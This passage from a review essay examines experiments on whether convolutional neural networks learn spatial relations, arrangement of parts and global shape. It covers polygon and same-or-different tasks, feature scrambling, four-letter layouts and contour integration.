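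The polygons give the clearest example of a local solution. In training, the corners measured 60 degrees for triangles, 90 for squares and 108 for pentagons. The correct answer was always "more" when the dot was in a pentagon and "fewer" when it was in a triangle, so the other polygon mattered only when the dot was in a square. Baker and colleagues speculate that the networks used the corner angles.

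The test results fit this suggestion well. The new polygons had six, eight or ten sides, with corners of 120, 135 and 144 degrees. All of these are wider than a pentagon's, so a network that had learned to answer "more" when there were wide corners near the dot would answer "more" every time. AlexNet answered "more" on all 100 test images after all its layers were retrained, and on 99 of them after only the last layer was retrained.

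A network can also use shortcuts in the same-or-different task. The 20 shapes form only 20 "same" pairs and 190 "different" ones, and the held-out images contained the same shapes as the training images, at other positions and sizes. AlexNet could therefore have reached 82% accuracy by learning which features go together in particular pairs. On 60 images with new shapes of the same style, its accuracy fell to 58%, and it labeled every pair of rectangles "same". Random guessing would score at least 58% about one time in eight.

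ResNet-50 barely learned this task, even after 70 passes through the training images. Baker and colleagues find this puzzling and wonder whether AlexNet's fully connected layers help it relate distant features. But earlier studies they review found that ResNets did better than AlexNet on such tasks, so ResNet-50's failure here may be due to the training settings and is weak evidence about its architecture.

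The enclosure results are more favourable to networks than the article's conclusion suggests. ResNet-50 was almost perfect on held-out images and scored 76.7% on contours with a more complicated outline, which guessing would almost never achieve on 60 images. It did much worse on squares (59.7%) and on contours enlarged to 80% of the image's width (60.0%). The large contours tested for a shortcut, since a network that only detects whether the dot is close to a contour should miss dots in the middle of a large one.

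To see what AlexNet had learned, Baker and colleagues mapped its answers for every possible position of the dot in two images. With a single contour and no fragments, it answered "inside" for nearly all positions inside the contour and for most positions outside it. With fragments present, its errors didn't follow the fragments in any obvious way, so closeness to a contour can't be the whole explanation either. However, they mapped these answers for AlexNet, not for ResNet-50, the network that had mastered the task.

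These experiments show that high accuracy on held-out images is poor evidence that a network has learned a relation. They are less conclusive about what convolutional networks could learn, because the training figures were so uniform. Baker and colleagues expect more varied training to widen the range of shapes a network can handle, but only to shapes that resemble those it was trained on.

### Moving a part or changing its relation

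Global shape concerns relations within one object, unlike sameness, which is a relation between two. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) studied relations between an object's parts in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*. People are particularly sensitive to these relations. One hypothesis is that this sensitivity comes from learning to classify objects, because the relations help identify an object. If so, networks that learn to classify objects should become sensitive to them too.

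Moving the handle of Biederman's cup from the side to the top changes the spatial relation between the parts, while sliding it down the side does not. Malhotra and colleagues deformed objects in precisely controlled ways and found that the number of relational changes best predicted people's behaviour. Convolutional networks were equally sensitive to all the deformations, relational or not.

A network that responds as strongly to a relational change as to any other change still registers some difference when the arrangement of parts changes. Its equal sensitivity shows that it gives relational changes no special weight, which is a weaker finding than "no access" to global shape.

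Malhotra and colleagues then changed the training so that only relations between parts could identify the classes. This did not make the networks more sensitive to relations in general. This result counts more strongly against the networks than their behaviour after ordinary training, because it can't be explained by other cues being easier to learn.

They conclude that people interpret a change in relations as a change in the physical object behind the image, and that networks trained to classify images do not. The results support the claim about networks better than the claim about people. Classification training isn't enough to produce sensitivity to relations, but we can infer little from that about what produces it in people, and other kinds of training might produce it in networks.

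Related experiments in *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) give some reason to think that people's attention to shape doesn't come only from learning which features are useful. In an unfamiliar set of images, people focused on shape and overlooked many other features, even ones that predicted the category better than shape did.

### Scrambling features instead of pixels

In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) rearranged the features inside a network, which avoided the seams that shuffled photographs have.

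A base network was trained first, with final units that each covered only a small window of the image, for instance 11 or 23 pixels out of 224. Its weights were then fixed, its averaging and classification layers were removed, and its grid of features was passed to a second network. The second network combines neighbouring positions step by step until its units cover the whole image. Moving the features around the grid changes their arrangement without altering the features themselves or adding false edges.

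The researchers did this with about 75,000 hand-drawn sketches in 125 classes, about 37,000 photographs of animals in 50 classes, and ImageNet. With small windows, adding the second network greatly improved accuracy on sketches and slightly improved it on photographs. Several controls tested whether arrangement was responsible:

| Change to the second network or its input | Result |
|---|---|
| It processes each position separately | Only a slight improvement over the base network |
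| It trains on features in one fixed scrambled order | A smaller improvement on sketches, none on photographs |
| It trains normally, then gets randomly scrambled features | A large loss on sketches, a smaller one on ImageNet, the smallest on animal photographs |
| It trains normally, then gets features swapped only with neighbours | A much smaller loss |

The result with a fixed scrambled order is the most informative. Because every image was scrambled in the same way, the grid still contained all the original information, and the second network could adapt to the new order during training. It gained less from the scrambled grid than from the normal one because its small filters combine adjacent positions, which no longer held adjacent parts of the drawing. The advantage of the normal order therefore came from relations between nearby features, which a network that only adds up local evidence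 couldn't have used.

A convolutional network can therefore learn to use the arrangement of parts in sketches, and it does so without special instruction when there is no texture to rely on.

Even within ImageNet, the effect of scrambling varied widely between classes. Farahat and colleagues gave each class a score that combines how many of its images the network labels correctly with how often the network is right when it assigns that label. With 11-pixel windows, classes kept between 5% and 91% of their score after scrambling. Zebra, rapeseed and brain coral were among the least affected, and water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart among the most. For the animal photographs, the range was only 61% to 96%. A test that uses animals may therefore underestimate how much a network relies on arrangement for other kinds of objects.

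### Pieces of intermediate size

The scrambling results show that arrangement matters, but not over what distance. On sketches, windows larger than 47 pixels brought little further improvement, and a 47-pixel square covers only 4.4% of the image.

Farahat and colleagues also searched for the smallest part of each image that a network could still classify correctly. They cropped the image from each corner to 75% of its height and width, enlarged the four crops to full size, and repeated this with every crop that the network classified correctly. Each step removed 44% of the area. A network with large windows could recognize objects from less of the image than one with small windows, although one might expect it to need more. For a zebra, the face or some of the stripes were enough.

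This happens because a larger feature can be more specific. An 11-pixel window may hold a few lines that occur in dozens of classes, so a network limited to such windows has to collect evidence from all over the picture. A network that can combine those lines into a face can classify the picture from the face alone. Adding the second network also made the smallest crops smaller, except when the researchers scrambled its input.

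The search is biased because it takes the deepest success among a rapidly growing number of crops, which gives the networks many chances to be right by luck. For animal photographs, some of the smallest correctly classified crops came from classes that the networks tend to name when they can't identify anything. A network that recognizes a horse from its head alone may also still use the rest of the horse when it is visible.

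Farahat and colleagues write that the arrangement of parts helped the networks build features of intermediate size. Despite the study's title, they found no evidence that the networks integrated information over the whole object. They think the training goal explains this more than the architecture does. A short curve occurs in too many classes to identify a horse. The complete outline of a horse would identify it, but almost never looks the same in two pictures. A horse's head is distinctive and appears in most pictures of horses, so the networks are most likely to learn it.

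### Four letters in different layouts

Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, built patterns out of four letters. In the local task, classes had different letters in the same layout. In the configural task, they had the same letters in different layouts, so no single letter could identify the class.

Each task had 24 classes. The researchers trained seven networks on 4 to 20 of these classes and tested the networks on four others. In each trial, the network received one example of each new class and a rotated or resized version of one of those examples. The example at the smallest distance from the altered version counted as the network's answer, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

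The networks learned both tasks. They did relatively poorly on layouts when trained on only four classes, but accuracy rose quickly with more classes, even though the total number of training images stayed the same. The same-or-different experiment used just 20 shapes of a single style, so a lack of variety may explain its result.

Jang and colleagues found that networks trained on the local task also did fairly well on the layout task, perhaps because they had learned the letters' relative positions. When the researchers shuffled those positions throughout training and testing, this transfer largely disappeared, and the two tasks depended on separate information.

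They next built patterns from nine letters that had not appeared in training. Accuracy on the local task dropped sharply, while accuracy on layouts hardly changed. This comes close to meeting Baker and colleagues' requirement for an abstract relation, since the arrangement remained recognizable when its parts were new.

A less impressive explanation is that the network may be relying on a coarse filter. When blurred, all the letters become dark spots of about the same size, so if the layouts differ in where the spots are, new letters look much like the old ones. The network would still be using the layout of the whole pattern, which is more than AlexNet seemed to do with broken circles and squares. But it might fail if the parts differed greatly in size or darkness. Patterns that mix letters with small dots and large blocks would test this.

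When both the letters and their layout identified the class during training, the networks did much better when tested with the layout alone than with the letters alone. Jang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for configuration because the result holds under rotation and resizing. The networks may also favor the layout because four spots are easier to extract than the strokes of a letter. In photographs, the easier cue is often a texture or a distinctive part, so networks trained on them may not show the same preference.

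Recurrent networks did not favour layout more than feedforward ones did, which agrees with the results on Frankenstein silhouettes. A vision transformer favoured layout more than a ResNet did, with both pretrained on ImageNet. In the feedforward networks, units in early layers responded more selectively to particular letters, and units in later layers to particular layouts.

The researchers report similar results with photographs of faces. Faces suit this kind of training because everyone has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a network has to tell people apart by the details and spacing of these parts. A network that identifies objects from a wheel or a beak has much less need for spacing. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* reports that two quite different networks trained on faces, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes to both the features and their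 configuration.

### Linking edge elements into a contour

An object's outline is often interrupted, for instance by a branch in front of it, and people easily join the visible stretches. Many theories explain this with recurrent connections, which AlexNet lacks. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether AlexNet could link the stretches without them.

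Each image contains 256 small striped patches on a slightly irregular 16 by 16 grid. In half of the images, 12 of the patches line up along a hidden path, so that each continues the direction of the one before. Each of these images is paired with one in which the same 12 patches point in random directions and the other 244 are identical. The network can't tell the two images apart from any single patch or from the spacing, so it has to compare the orientations of several patches.

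The researchers trained a simple classifier on the responses of each layer of AlexNet. With random weights, no layer gave more than 60% accuracy. The best layer reached 68% after training on ImageNet, and 94.3% after further training of the whole network on contours. AlexNet's architecture can therefore support this ability quite well, but training on photographs produced only a little of it.

The linking probably happens in stages. An early unit responds to the orientation of one patch. A later unit covers two or three neighbouring patches and can respond when their orientations form a smooth path. Units in the next layers combine these short paths into longer ones. In line with this, Doshi and colleagues found that receptive fields need to grow gradually from layer to layer, and that accuracy was only 59.6% using the second convolutional layer but 91.5% using the last pooling layer.

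They also checked for shortcuts by calculating which pixels most affected the answer "contour present". These pixels were concentrated along the hidden path for the late layer but not for the early layer. This rules out a strategy based on the background, but a network that only counts aligned pairs of neighbours would also be most affected by patches on the path.

By a rough calculation, counting aligned pairs of neighbouring patches could detect the contour with about 86% accuracy. The grid has 930 pairs of neighbours, including diagonal ones. Suppose a pair counts as aligned if both patches point within 15 degrees of the line between them. A random patch does so one time in six, so about 26 pairs are aligned by chance, give or take 5. A gently curved path of 12 patches adds about 11 more. Guessing "contour" whenever the count is above 31 would then be right about 86% of the time. AlexNet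 scored 94%, so it probably linked more than two patches at a time, but its lead over pair counting is only about 8 points, compared with 44 points over chance. A direct test would compare images containing one long path with images that have the same number of aligned pairs scattered across them.

How closely the network resembled people depended on its training. It matched their sensitivity to curvature when the researchers trained it specifically on gradual curves, with turns of about 20 degrees. Further training produced another human effect, uncrowding, where adding more distractors around a figure makes it easier to judge instead of harder. Earlier work had suggested that feedforward networks can't show this effect. Doshi and colleagues present their results as proof that a feedforward hierarchy can produce these effects, but say they don't think people learn contour integration by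 practising this task.

Recognizing an object by its shape requires much more than finding a contour. The correct answer is "present" for both an arc and an S-shaped curve, so the network can discard the path's shape once it has found the path. To recognize a bear, it would have to retain where the contour bends, how the bends are arranged and which side of the line is the animal. The 2018 outline drawings had unbroken lines, so linking was not the difficulty there.

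### Where the studies disagree

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because "relations" means something different in each study. Farahat and colleagues show that networks use the arrangement of nearby features, but agree with the sceptics that the networks they tested don't use global shape. Malhotra and colleagues deny that classification training makes networks sensitive to relations in general. Farahat and colleagues cite an earlier version of that work as showing that networks become more sensitive to the particular relations that identify their classes, which is compatible with that denial.

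Jang and colleagues and Baker and colleagues come closer to contradicting each other, since both changed the figures after training and got opposite results. But the letter task required less of the network, which received one pattern at a time while a distance formula outside it compared the patterns. In the same-or-different task, the network itself had to separate two shapes in one image and compare them. The new letters also resembled the old ones more than rectangles resemble rounded blobs.

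The evidence now favours the view that convolutional networks can use the arrangement of parts. Ordinary convolutional networks learned layouts of letters, sketches and hidden contours, all of which require a network to combine separate parts. Their neglect of arrangement after training on photographs is therefore at least partly a default that training can change. Results from some models that solve visual anagrams suggest that this change doesn't require special training on relations between parts.

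The evidence on abstract relations points the other way, but there is less of it. *A failure to learn object shape geometry* reports another negative result, from six convolutional networks trained to tell possible objects from impossible ones, a task that depends on how an object's parts fit together. So far, networks have succeeded mostly on new figures that resemble the training figures at some scale, as the new letters did. Training on hundreds of shapes in many styles, then testing on a style left out of training, would show whether AlexNet and ResNet-50 failed because of convolution or because they were trained on only 20 blobs.
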